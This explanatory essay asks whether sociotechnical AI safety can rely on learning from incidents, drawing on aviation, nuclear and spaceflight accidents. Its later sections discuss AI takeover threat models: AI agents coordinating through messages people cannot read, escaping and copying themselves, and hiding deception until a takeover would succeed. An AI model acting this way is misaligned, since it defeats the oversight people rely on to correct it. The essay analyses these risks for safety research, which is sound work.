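# Learning from incidents as an assumption of sociotechnical AI safety

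## The question and its terms

Sociotechnical AI safety is an approach to preventing harm from artificial intelligence that treats safety as a property of the whole system of models, people, organisations and rules. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Much other work on AI safety concentrates on the model alone. Researchers train it to refuse dangerous requests, score it on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), or attack it to find its weak points. People who take the sociotechnical view can value this work, but they deny that it can show a system to be safe, because the same model may do no harm in one setting and a great deal in another.

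Aircraft fly safely even though weather forecasts from AI models are sometimes wrong. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, explains that real-time measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. An engineer who looked only at the model would try to lower its error rate, which would improve its reliability. A single component can be reliable by itself, but safety depends on how the crew, the airline and the instruments use the forecast. Dobbe also gives the reverse case, in which a facial recognition system that works perfectly can be a dependable tool for marginalising a group.

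Institutions of this kind have usually improved after something went wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that organisations often adopt and enforce a precaution only after a disaster. Anyone who relies on institutions for AI safety therefore seems to assume that there will be failures that people can survive, understand and act on in time. Researchers disagree about whether AI failures will be like this. If AI systems became far more capable than people within months, people might be unable to respond to any serious failure after the first.

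### What the approach expects accidents to teach

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces three branches of AI research to the dangers that shaped them: extinction for AI safety, inequality for research on fair machine learning, and accidents for research on robots and vehicles that work around people. Sociotechnical AI safety takes many of its methods, including its reliance on incidents, from the study of accidents. Some of its supporters now want to apply those methods to the risk of extinction as well, but accident investigation normally assumes that people will survive to learn from the findings.

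In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues set out fifteen research proposals that grew out of discussions in 2023 among people who usually work apart. One proposal is to study AI accidents in their social setting. They expect this to show how systems fail in real use, and above all to expose harmful relationships between parts that have no obvious flaw in isolation. Their example is the recommender system, the software that picks which post or video a person sees next. Where such a system has manipulated its users, the problem is easiest to see as a feedback loop in which the algorithm and people's behavior shape each other, which someone examining only the code could miss.

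In their agenda, Curtis and colleagues cite the inquiry into the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as a precedent and a reason for optimism about avoiding repeated failures. Avoiding a repeat presupposes that the first failure left the investigators in place. Curtis and colleagues add that investigators can do little in retrospect without good monitoring. Somebody has to build that monitoring beforehand, guided by predictions of what may fail. Learning from accidents therefore also depends on foresight, and a kind of failure that nobody predicted may leave a poor record.

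Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, develops the idea through a single case. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Macrae, who studies risk in organisations, analysed 48 documents on the crash from federal investigators, companies and the press. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path. It registered an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but a rule meant to filter out false alarms delayed any response by one second. Even after that delay, the system was designed not to perform emergency braking, on the assumption that the human operator would step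 in. The operator had been looking down for much of the drive.

A repair to the classifier would have dealt with one link in this. Macrae also records that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one some months earlier, had no formal safety management system, and disabled the car's built-in emergency brakes whenever its own software was driving. He sorts the causes into five sources of risk:

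- structural, from the way parts of the system interact
- organisational, from supervision, staffing and safety management
- technological, from the limits and design of the equipment
- epistemic, from what people know and fail to find out
- cultural, from shared habits and beliefs, such as trust in endless human vigilance

Accidents, then, should reveal weaknesses across an entire organisation. Macrae calls the scheme provisional because it rests on one crash. His paper also documents a failure to learn. Before Herzberg's death, one Uber test car had driven on the pavement and another had nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane, and reportedly nobody reviewed these events for several days. An experienced manager complained that the fleet had outgrown the staff available to analyse what it did. Macrae calls this "learning lag" and proposes letting organisations run such systems only as fast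 and as widely as they can learn from them. He adds that learning requires transparency about the whole system, event recorders, shared data, specialist staff, independent investigations, formal safety governance, and a culture in which people can report problems without fear. Much of this list comes from aviation, whose crash investigators he had already presented as a model in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021).

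### Takeoff and the kinds of failure

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed. A *near miss*, like the Uber car on the pavement, is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

A failure is *survivable* if people can still correct the system and the institutions around it afterwards, and *decisive* if they cannot. The distinction does not depend on the number of deaths. An accident that killed thousands would be survivable if governments and companies could still change what they were doing. A decisive failure might kill nobody on the day it happened, if AI systems took control of computers and infrastructure and people could not regain it.

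A failure is *legible* if people notice it, trace it to its cause and recognise it as evidence of a wider danger. A fault that engineers find, patch and then forget is a survivable failure but not a legible one. A *warning shot* is a survivable failure that many people take as a sign of worse to come. The *learning loop* is the sequence from a failure through detection, investigation and decision to a change that is in force.

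*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, follows common usage in calling a takeoff slow if it lasts years and fast if it lasts months or even minutes, and notes that a fast takeoff may be impossible. The US investigators of the Tempe crash published their final report the year after it happened. A learning loop of that length would fit inside a takeoff of several years, perhaps more than once, but a takeoff of a few months would be over before the report came out.

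Two further terms describe when failure might become decisive. An AI system or group of systems has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it would succeed in an attempt to take control from humanity. The *first critical try* is the first time AI systems could take control, so safety depends on their not choosing to.

With these terms the assumption comes apart into five conditions. Learning from incidents protects people against a decisive failure only if:

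1. a survivable failure occurs first;
2. someone notices it and explains it;
3. the lesson holds for later, more capable systems;
4. companies or governments change their rules because of it;
5. the change comes in time.

One incident can meet some of these but not others. The Tempe crash was survivable and produced an unusually full explanation. Learning from the earlier near misses stalled because nobody examined them promptly. Macrae also mentions two almost identical fatal accidents, in 2016 and 2019, in which Tesla cars drove under the sides of lorries while on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The second happened even though investigators had reported on the first in 2017.

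People will often learn nothing from a single incident, but many incidents give them many chances to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that each survivable failure independently has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a lasting improvement. The chance of at least one improvement is then 19 per cent after two failures and about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰) after twenty. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a company that ignored one warning for commercial reasons will probably ignore the next for the same reasons. Still, the calculation shows why the number of survivable failures before a decisive one matters so much.

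### Two answers

On one view, there will be plenty of chances to learn as AI advances. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records the argument that people will build advanced AI gradually and under human guidance, learning more at each stage and adding safeguards as they go. A related argument is that, without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe the early signs, debate them and respond. The essay "AI as Normal Technology" is a well-known statement of this outlook. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the argument that AI systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that threaten extinction, and that "presumably we will learn from that". The Tempe crash is an example of a lesser failure, but the Tesla crashes are a reason not to assume that we will learn from such failures.

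On the other view, the first serious failure ends the chance to learn. Systems too weak to take control would either cause modest trouble or give no sign of danger, and once a system was strong enough to succeed, nobody would be left in a position to hold an inquiry. Speed makes this worse. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk, contrasted the milliseconds an automated process needs to take its next step with the weeks an organisation needs to discuss results and decide. A developer who stops to think is at a serious disadvantage against a less careful rival, who can put the AI straight back to work on improving itself. Krueger did allow that norms might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. He also co-wrote the sociotechnical research agenda, so the worry does not come only from people who distrust institutions. *AI Safety* (2024) adds that lessons from one incident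 may reach other AI systems too slowly to keep pace with their growing abilities.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "gradual", which can mean that progress comes in small steps or that the steps come slowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two. It holds that AI progress does not appear to be sharply discontinuous, so developers can test their safety methods and catch mistaken assumptions as abilities grow. But it declines to assume any limit on the speed of progress, and warns that an acceleration could leave very little time to notice problems and react. Small steps make it more likely that a survivable failure comes first, but they don't help a legislature that needs three years to pass a law if the steps come quickly. The survey of scepticism similarly replies to people who expect a soft takeoff that ten or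 twenty years is a short time for changes that affect so many sectors at once.

The pessimistic answer also depends on conditions. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides a fast catastrophe into three steps. Very high intelligence has to yield enough knowledge, that knowledge has to turn into control over things that matter, and the resulting power has to be misused. The paper argues that people who disagree about fast takeoff are really disagreeing about which step is implausible. If the step from knowledge to control took years, say because an AI system had to wait for people to grant it access to factories or banks, there might be time for survivable failures even after a sudden jump in intelligence.

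Kroll and colleagues do not accept the terms of this dispute. They reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future inventions because, they argue, these draw attention away from how risk arises in real systems. That is a defensible choice of what to study, but it leaves open whether the institutions they recommend would have time to work.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Critics of the sociotechnical approach could be making the strong claim that it is useless without incidents, or the weak claim that it works less well without them.

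The strong claim is hard to sustain. Of the agenda's fifteen proposals, only one is about studying accidents. Others include support for whistleblowers, consultation of affected groups before deployment, and designs that are easier to inspect, and none of these has to wait for a disaster. Researchers have also studied organisations that must learn without disasters. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recounts how she and her colleagues began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant in the 1980s. One of the criteria for such "high reliability organisations" is a reluctance to learn their main task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". They can learn from near misses, other organisations' failures and simulations. Kroll and colleagues recommend similar exercises for AI, including the premortem, in which a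 team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies hazard analysis, which also needs no prior accident, to AI.

The weak claim still holds. Roberts notes that the organisations she studied had taken many years to become as reliable as researchers found them, and a fast takeoff would not allow that much time. A further difficulty concerns motive more than knowledge. Kroll and colleagues find that before many famous disasters, people knew the hazards well and organisations failed to act on them. Engineers had warned against launching Challenger in the cold, for example, and managers launched it anyway. On that evidence, an accident often adds little to what some insiders already know, and its main effect is to make the people in charge listen. A premortem can uncover a danger without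 giving anyone the power to delay a profitable release. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that staff don't have to argue the case each time.

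## How aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight learned from accidents

Commercial aviation is the usual model for learning from accidents, and the loss of TWA Flight 800 shows each stage of the process. The Boeing 747 exploded on 17 July 1996, minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. US airlines must report any accident at once to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Divers recovered more than 95 per cent of the aircraft from the sea bed, and investigators rebuilt much of the fuselage in a hangar. By December the NTSB had enough evidence to recommend that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, reduce the flammable vapour in fuel tanks. Its final report, in August 2000, concluded that vapour in the centre tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit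 in wiring outside the tank.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order anyone to make them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries and regard this as a strength. Companies cooperate more readily with an agency that cannot punish them, and taking part gives them access to information about the accident. For similar reasons, the FAA has NASA run its confidential scheme for reporting near misses. The drawback is that recommendations can take years to be adopted. The FAA must respond to each one but may disagree, and for years it considered the main remedy, filling the empty space in the fuel tanks with nonflammable gas, too expensive. It changed its position after its own engineers developed a cheaper system, and in July 2008 it issued a rule that gave airlines about nine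 years to refit existing passenger jets. The NTSB tracks what happens to its recommendations, and it had kept this one on its public list of "most wanted" improvements.

The first recommendation came five months after the accident, the full explanation after four years, the rule after twelve and the completed refit after about twenty-one. In 2001, while the argument about the remedy continued, the centre fuel tank of a Thai Airways 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok and killed a crew member. Such slow learning was tolerable because this fault very rarely destroyed an aircraft.

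### How much safer flying became

Arnold Barnett of MIT measures the safety of air travel by the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives these worldwide estimates:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
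| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, roughly halving every ten years. Barnett credits better equipment, such as collision-warning systems, along with extensive training and the work of bodies like the FAA and the NTSB. He did not try to estimate how much each contributed, and better engineering would presumably have brought some of the improvement even if nobody had investigated a crash. Countries have also not gained equally. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries faced 36.5 times the risk of those in the safest group.

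As aviation has become safer, it has had fewer accidents to study. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) gives this as one reason for learning from ordinary flights too.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five dangerous technologies, puts the average dose to residents within fifty miles at less than 1 per cent of their annual dose from background radiation. The accident was a financial disaster for the company that owned the plant.

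Reform began much sooner after the Three Mile Island accident than it did after Flight 800. A presidential commission reported in October 1979. In December, nine months after the accident, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and circulates reports of what has gone wrong. The federal regulator published an action plan in May 1980, though the plants needed years to carry it out. Kroll and colleagues count nuclear power among the industries that changed once they recognised that their survival depended on safe practice. Another meltdown at any plant might have turned the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

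The nuclear industry could have learned most of the technical lesson of Three Mile Island from an earlier near miss, but almost nobody acted on it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling too early. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators new instructions, but eighteen months later it had still not done so.

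### Which failures teach the most

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets because a failed launch is hard to mistake for a successful one. According to the summary in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. The researchers estimated that 89 per cent of the knowledge gained from failures remained a year later, against 34 per cent of the knowledge gained from successes. The organisations learned little from near misses and small failures.

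Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which accidents taught airlines most. They collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error or faulty maintenance. To measure how varied the causes were, they used the index

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the causes that fall into category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64, and a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error score 1.10. Haunschild and Sullivan then tested whether the variety of causes over the previous three years predicted how many accidents and incidents an airline had next, allowing for its size, age, profits and number of past events.

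The average rate was about 4 events per 100,000 departures. Airlines whose past events were more varied, by one standard deviation on the index, had about 0.9 fewer. A similar increase in the number of past events was associated with a fall of only about 0.2. Airlines learned from repetition only in the simplest cases, where each event had a single cause.

An airline executive gave an example of why variety among incidents might matter. One of the airline's pilots took off without having the ice removed from the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. Each event looked like individual carelessness, but when the airline considered them together, it found a common cause in its own pressure for punctual departures. An airline that keeps having the same accident is more likely to blame the pilot and look no further.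 Blaming the pilot is widespread even in aviation. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis of US accident investigations from 1999 to 2006, which attributed 96 per cent of the accidents largely to the flight crew.

Haunschild and Sullivan found no sign that large carriers with many types of aircraft gained the same benefit from variety in their own accidents, although these carriers' accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. They suggest that complicated organisations have more internal politics and more departments that do not talk to each other. The large AI companies, which sell one model for thousands of purposes, may have more in common with these carriers than with a small airline flying one type of plane.

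*The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a later paper, gives reason to doubt how much learning such studies have measured. It lists both of them among those that use variants of a standard method, which predicts the next failure from the running totals of past successes and failures. When the researchers tried this method on random data in which, by construction, nobody learned anything, the results showed strong learning from failure. To see why, suppose we cut a random series of launches into stretches that each end with a failure. Within each stretch, the failure comes after the successes have accumulated, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The total of failures then rises by one just as a new run of successes begins, so failures seem to make further failure less likely.

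They then examined American liver transplants. Using the standard method, they again found learning, but they found about twice as much in random data made to resemble the hospital records as in the records themselves. When they instead compared each patient with the previous one at the same hospital, they found that a patient was slightly more likely to die if the previous patient had died within a day. This second test is narrow, since no hospital could reorganise itself between one operation and the next. The paper does not deny that organisations learn from failure. Its criticism applies most directly to Madsen and Desai, whose evidence came from cumulative failures. Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window, which is closer to the remedy the paper recommends, and their main result concerns the variety of accidents more than the number.

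The launch industry also has a worse overall record than the airlines. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* counts 419 failures in 4,936 launches, or about one in twelve. A 2017 NASA forecast put the worldwide failure rate at no better than one in 25 by 2030. According to The Space Review, the industry is usually good at finding out why a rocket failed but bad at applying the answer elsewhere. After one failure, engineers inspected the wiring of existing boosters, ran new tests and developed tools to prevent damage, but the same failure happened again twelve years later.

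### When trial and error works

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1988) argued that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and recovering from them. He called this strategy resilience and contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to prevent harm. He objected to what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology until its problems have been solved. He argued that people who never make small mistakes have little to learn from.

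Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that it refuted his case for trial and error, since accidents are a normal part of life. But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had made an exception for the largest disasters. They wrote that in a world where the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky's argument therefore applies to survivable failures, and people who fear a decisive failure from AI can accept it without changing their minds.

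Morone and Woodhouse began with similar doubts about whether trial and error could cope with modern technology. An error might affect the whole planet or do irreversible damage. Its effects might also stay hidden for decades. Persuasive evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful took some twenty-five years to emerge. And regulators could not monitor all of the more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use. Morone and Woodhouse therefore expected to find that American regulators had done their job badly.

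Farmers noticed in the nineteenth century that spraying pesticides killed bees, and by the 1890s they were waiting to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. British anger over arsenic on imported American apples in the 1920s led exporters to limit the residues. Houseflies in Sweden became resistant to DDT within two years of its introduction, and such failures pushed scientists to look for less persistent chemicals. The learning was slow, and people and wildlife suffered in the meantime, but the harm came in many small, visible incidents.

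Regulators put protection first where one error could have been catastrophic. In the 1970s, scientists feared that recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, might release a new disease. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment. For the rest, it required secure laboratories and organisms that were unlikely to survive outside them. As experiments went on without harm, it gradually relaxed the rules and eventually dropped all the bans. Nuclear regulators also assumed that people would make errors and required reactors that could withstand them, but they tightened their rules over time. Morone and Woodhouse attribute this difference to the risks of DNA research being easier to contain and test.

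Morone and Woodhouse combine these practices into a five-part strategy. Regulators should guard against the worst outcome, err on the side of caution, test in advance, prioritize risks, and learn from experience. Because protection comes first, the errors people learn from should be survivable. They concede that luck explains part of the American record and that some of the harm may not have appeared yet. They were also much less hopeful about global warming, which nobody could contain and came from activities central to modern life.

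Regulators need both enough knowledge to choose a response to a danger and enough legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out, a distinction made in the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. NASA and the regulators of the Boeing 737 MAX had much of the knowledge but did not act on it in time.

### Lessons that organisations did not keep

The Challenger explosion began when a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's boosters failed in the cold. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but NASA had grown used to the damage because those flights had returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". NASA redesigned the joint that held the seal but continued to grow used to problems that had not yet caused an accident.

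In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up. Three months later another piece of foam struck Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. This time investigators read 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference in response to NASA having counted the Atlantis flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). The board that investigated Columbia concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had learned a lesson about seals from Challenger, but not to treat unexpected damage as a warning.

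After the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, efforts to learn from the accident began promptly but failed to prevent the second. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a false reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had persuaded regulators to accept the system by citing its performance in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

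Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to their flight manuals. In December its analysts estimated that the software fault, if not repaired, could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet, and the FAA did not allow it back into service until November 2020. People had noticed the first failure and largely understood it within days, but no adequate change was in force before the second accident, even though aviation has the best safety institutions in the world.

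Kroll and colleagues collect cases like these under six "unlearned lessons" and argue that AI developers are repeating all of them.

| Unlearned lesson | Earlier cases | What Kroll and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward growth and releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
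| Staff work in a permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies speak of an "AI race" and let others depend on unfinished products |
| Managers do not want bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harm or send it to their lawyers |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and on other models to guard the main one |
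| Operators take the blame | The Uber crash in Tempe, Air France 447 | Developers leave users to catch the model's mistakes |

The bank wasted a warning. Its risk department ran a test which showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, and in response it changed the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the test.

Because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, we cannot use their catalogue to estimate how often organisations do learn. But the same few faults recur in industries with little else in common, so AI companies seem unlikely to escape them simply because their technology is new.

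### The conditions for learning, and which of them AI shares

Aviation learned as well as it did partly because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft. A fault in one probably exists in the others, so a single investigation can protect them all. The rocket figures point the same way. In *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures*, medium-sized rockets flew more than 3,300 times and failed in about 7 per cent of launches, while the two giant Moon rockets, the American Saturn V and the Soviet N-1, flew seventeen times between them and failed five times. (They were also harder to build, so numbers cannot be the whole explanation.)

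AI has this advantage even more than aviation does. Huge numbers of people use copies of the same model, which should produce many failures to study, and a company can correct the copies it runs far faster than an airline can refit its planes. Unfortunately, the same uniformity also lets a fault cause damage everywhere at once, which did not happen with the 747's fuel tanks. Kroll and colleagues mention the faulty update to a widely used security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

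In the industries that learned, the damage from each accident was also limited. An air crash kills the people on board and sometimes others on the ground, but the people who have to investigate it survive. At Three Mile Island, a thick containment building limited the damage. The harm from most present uses of AI is limited too, as it was in the Tempe crash, but nothing guarantees this for a system that could take control from people. Developers can confine a model to a closed test environment, much as biologists confined their altered bacteria, but developers make their money by connecting the model to the outside world. Morone and Woodhouse noted that genetic research also faced new risks once it left the laboratory.

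Investigators need evidence that survives the accident. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and divers could recover the wreckage of Flight 800 from the sea bed. AI could provide evidence at least as good. Kroll and colleagues point out that software is easier to trace completely than many physical products, because programmers' tools automatically keep a history of every version. But developers tend not to record properly why they made a change or what they wanted the system to do, except in closely regulated areas such as medical devices and flight control. Investigators of AI accidents will therefore have the evidence they need only where somebody has decided in advance to keep these records.

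AI is furthest from meeting the last condition, a stable design. The fuel-tank rule that followed the 1996 explosion of Flight 800 was still useful in 2008 because airlines were still flying similar aircraft. AI companies replace their models far more often, so a rule that took 12 years would cover models that nobody had used in years, and findings about those models may not apply to their successors.

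Large internet companies offer one encouraging precedent for learning while the design keeps changing. They constantly alter their services but keep them running reliably through a discipline called Site Reliability Engineering. Staff write a review after each serious failure, and managers agree beforehand on an "error budget", an amount of downtime beyond which the team delays new features. Kroll and colleagues cite this as proof that ordinary safety methods apply to software too. They say the error budget works mainly because reliability engineers campaigned for managers to commit in advance to a long-term reputation for reliability, despite short-term pressure to release products. They argue that a company can make such a commitment by itself when it serves a long-term business interest, such as avoiding downtime, but that the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation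 when safety runs against the company's interests.

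## Whether survivable failures come before a decisive one

The first dispute about learning from AI incidents is whether people would be left to investigate them, which nobody doubted about the loss of Flight 800 or the accident at Three Mile Island. The answer depends on what AI systems could do if they tried to take control, and on whether any of them would try, or misbehave in some other noticeable way, before they were able to succeed.

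### The first critical try

People who doubt that we can learn from AI failures often say that humanity has to get AI right on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined what this could mean. Taken loosely, it applies to almost anything, even drinking from a new bottle of water, since someone who swallowed a deadly poison could not learn from the mistake. No one could learn from human extinction either, whatever caused it. People don't worry about bottled water because it almost never contains poison, so the phrase describes a real problem only where failure is reasonably likely.

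Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, citing the Moon landing. Engineers prepared for it in conditions that were safer than the real flight but similar enough to learn from. Even so, as Soares and Yudkowsky (2025) recall in *Will there be warning shots?*, a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch simulation in 1967. NASA worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven missions it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. People who fear a first critical try with AI mostly fear that there will be no such rehearsal, or none similar enough to the real thing.

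In Carlsmith's account, the argument runs like this:

1. At some point developers build an AI system that would succeed if it tried to take control from humanity.
2. Before that point, people are safe from a takeover because the system would fail. After it, they are safe only if the system does not try.
3. The system's motives therefore have to be good enough by the time it reaches that point, because people could not correct them after a successful takeover.

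Carlsmith regards the first step as uncertain and thinks people should try to prevent it. He also warns that they may not know when the moment has arrived, and that getting through it once would not end the danger, since developers would then build stronger systems. There may also be no single moment. An AI system's chance of success would probably rise from one model to the next, so several models in a row might have a modest chance. That would make a survivable failure more likely, because a system that made its attempt with a one-in-five chance would usually fail, and its failure would show people what they were dealing with.

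### Four kinds of decisive advantage

The argument above is about one very powerful AI, but several weaker ones might take control together. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, some of which leave people much more opportunity to correct a failure than others.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for people to lose control | Room to notice and correct a failure |
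|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | None once a capable agent has made its attempt |
| Coordination | Several agents try together, by agreement | Mainly beforehand, if people can detect or block the agents' communication |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short time, without any agreement | Perhaps a few days between one agent's attempt and the next |
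| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long time, without any agreement | Perhaps months between attempts |

An *agent* here is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue a goal. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share the same origin and work towards the same outcome in the world, so a unilateral takeover might involve thousands of copies. To prevent such a takeover, people would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI. That could be hard if one system improved itself much faster than the others.

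A coordinated takeover is harder to rule out, because the obvious defence against a powerful AI is another powerful AI. A company might need a powerful AI to stop an expert AI hacker, or to check work that its staff can no longer follow. No single system could then take over, but the systems checking one another might together be stronger than anyone left to oppose them. They would still need a way to coordinate, perhaps through messages people could not read. Carlsmith sees blocking such channels as an important defence while AI systems are only somewhat more capable than people. An attempt to open such a channel would be a survivable failure if somebody noticed it.

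Blocking communication between AI agents does not help if they can act together without it. A war or a natural disaster could give many AI systems the same opportunity at once. One agent's open bid for power could also prompt others to follow, either because it had weakened the authorities or because the others would be worse off if it were caught. People might then mistake the start of a decisive failure for an isolated incident they had time to study.

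Only a takeover spread over a long period necessarily includes survivable failures. Suppose an AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated AI does the same in another country six months later. People have those six months to deal with the first escape and make the second less likely. They lose control only if they keep failing to do so, so their position is similar to that of an aviation regulator after a crash.

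People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, described one way this could happen in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. People might hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems because the systems did the work better, and end up with little say in how it ran. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone. It is hard to see which event an investigator would then examine.

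### The case for small failures first

Shah thought this kind of drift was possible, but his main argument in the interview was hopeful. The argument that gradual progress will bring lesser failures before any that threaten extinction comes from him. He expected researchers to correct the underlying faults, and cited unfairness in AI systems as a precedent because people noticed it and a great deal of research followed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) object in *AI Risk Skepticism* that nobody knows how fast AI will take off or how a future system might fail.

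Shah also expected a warning because almost any story in which AI causes extinction, he argued, involves deception. If an AI did not hide its plans, people would interfere with them and turn it off. He would therefore be very surprised if extinction came without anyone having first caught an AI deceiving people on a less serious occasion. His interviewer suggested that people might see the deception and mistake it for an ordinary malfunction. Shah found it strange to suppose that nobody would investigate an AI that was deliberately withholding information, but he admitted that he had no particular argument that this could not happen.

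He now leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety of advanced AI and on alignment, which means giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. In December 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he still expected many of the problems to appear in advance. But he granted that AI systems will at some point become strong enough to take over, and that a system which knew where that point lay might do nothing suspicious until it had passed it. Safety methods developed on weaker systems would have to withstand that strategy.

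In the same interview, with Robert Wiblin, Shah separated an AI's abilities from its tendency to misbehave. He expects abilities to grow smoothly with the computing power and labour invested. The tendency to misbehave can change a good deal from one model to the next, because it depends on details of the last stages of training. This weakens the argument from gradual growth more than Shah seems to allow. Small failures come first if badly behaved systems exist while AI is still weak. But if a much worse model followed a series of well-behaved ones, the first seriously misbehaving system might already be strong.

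### When AI systems are nearly alike

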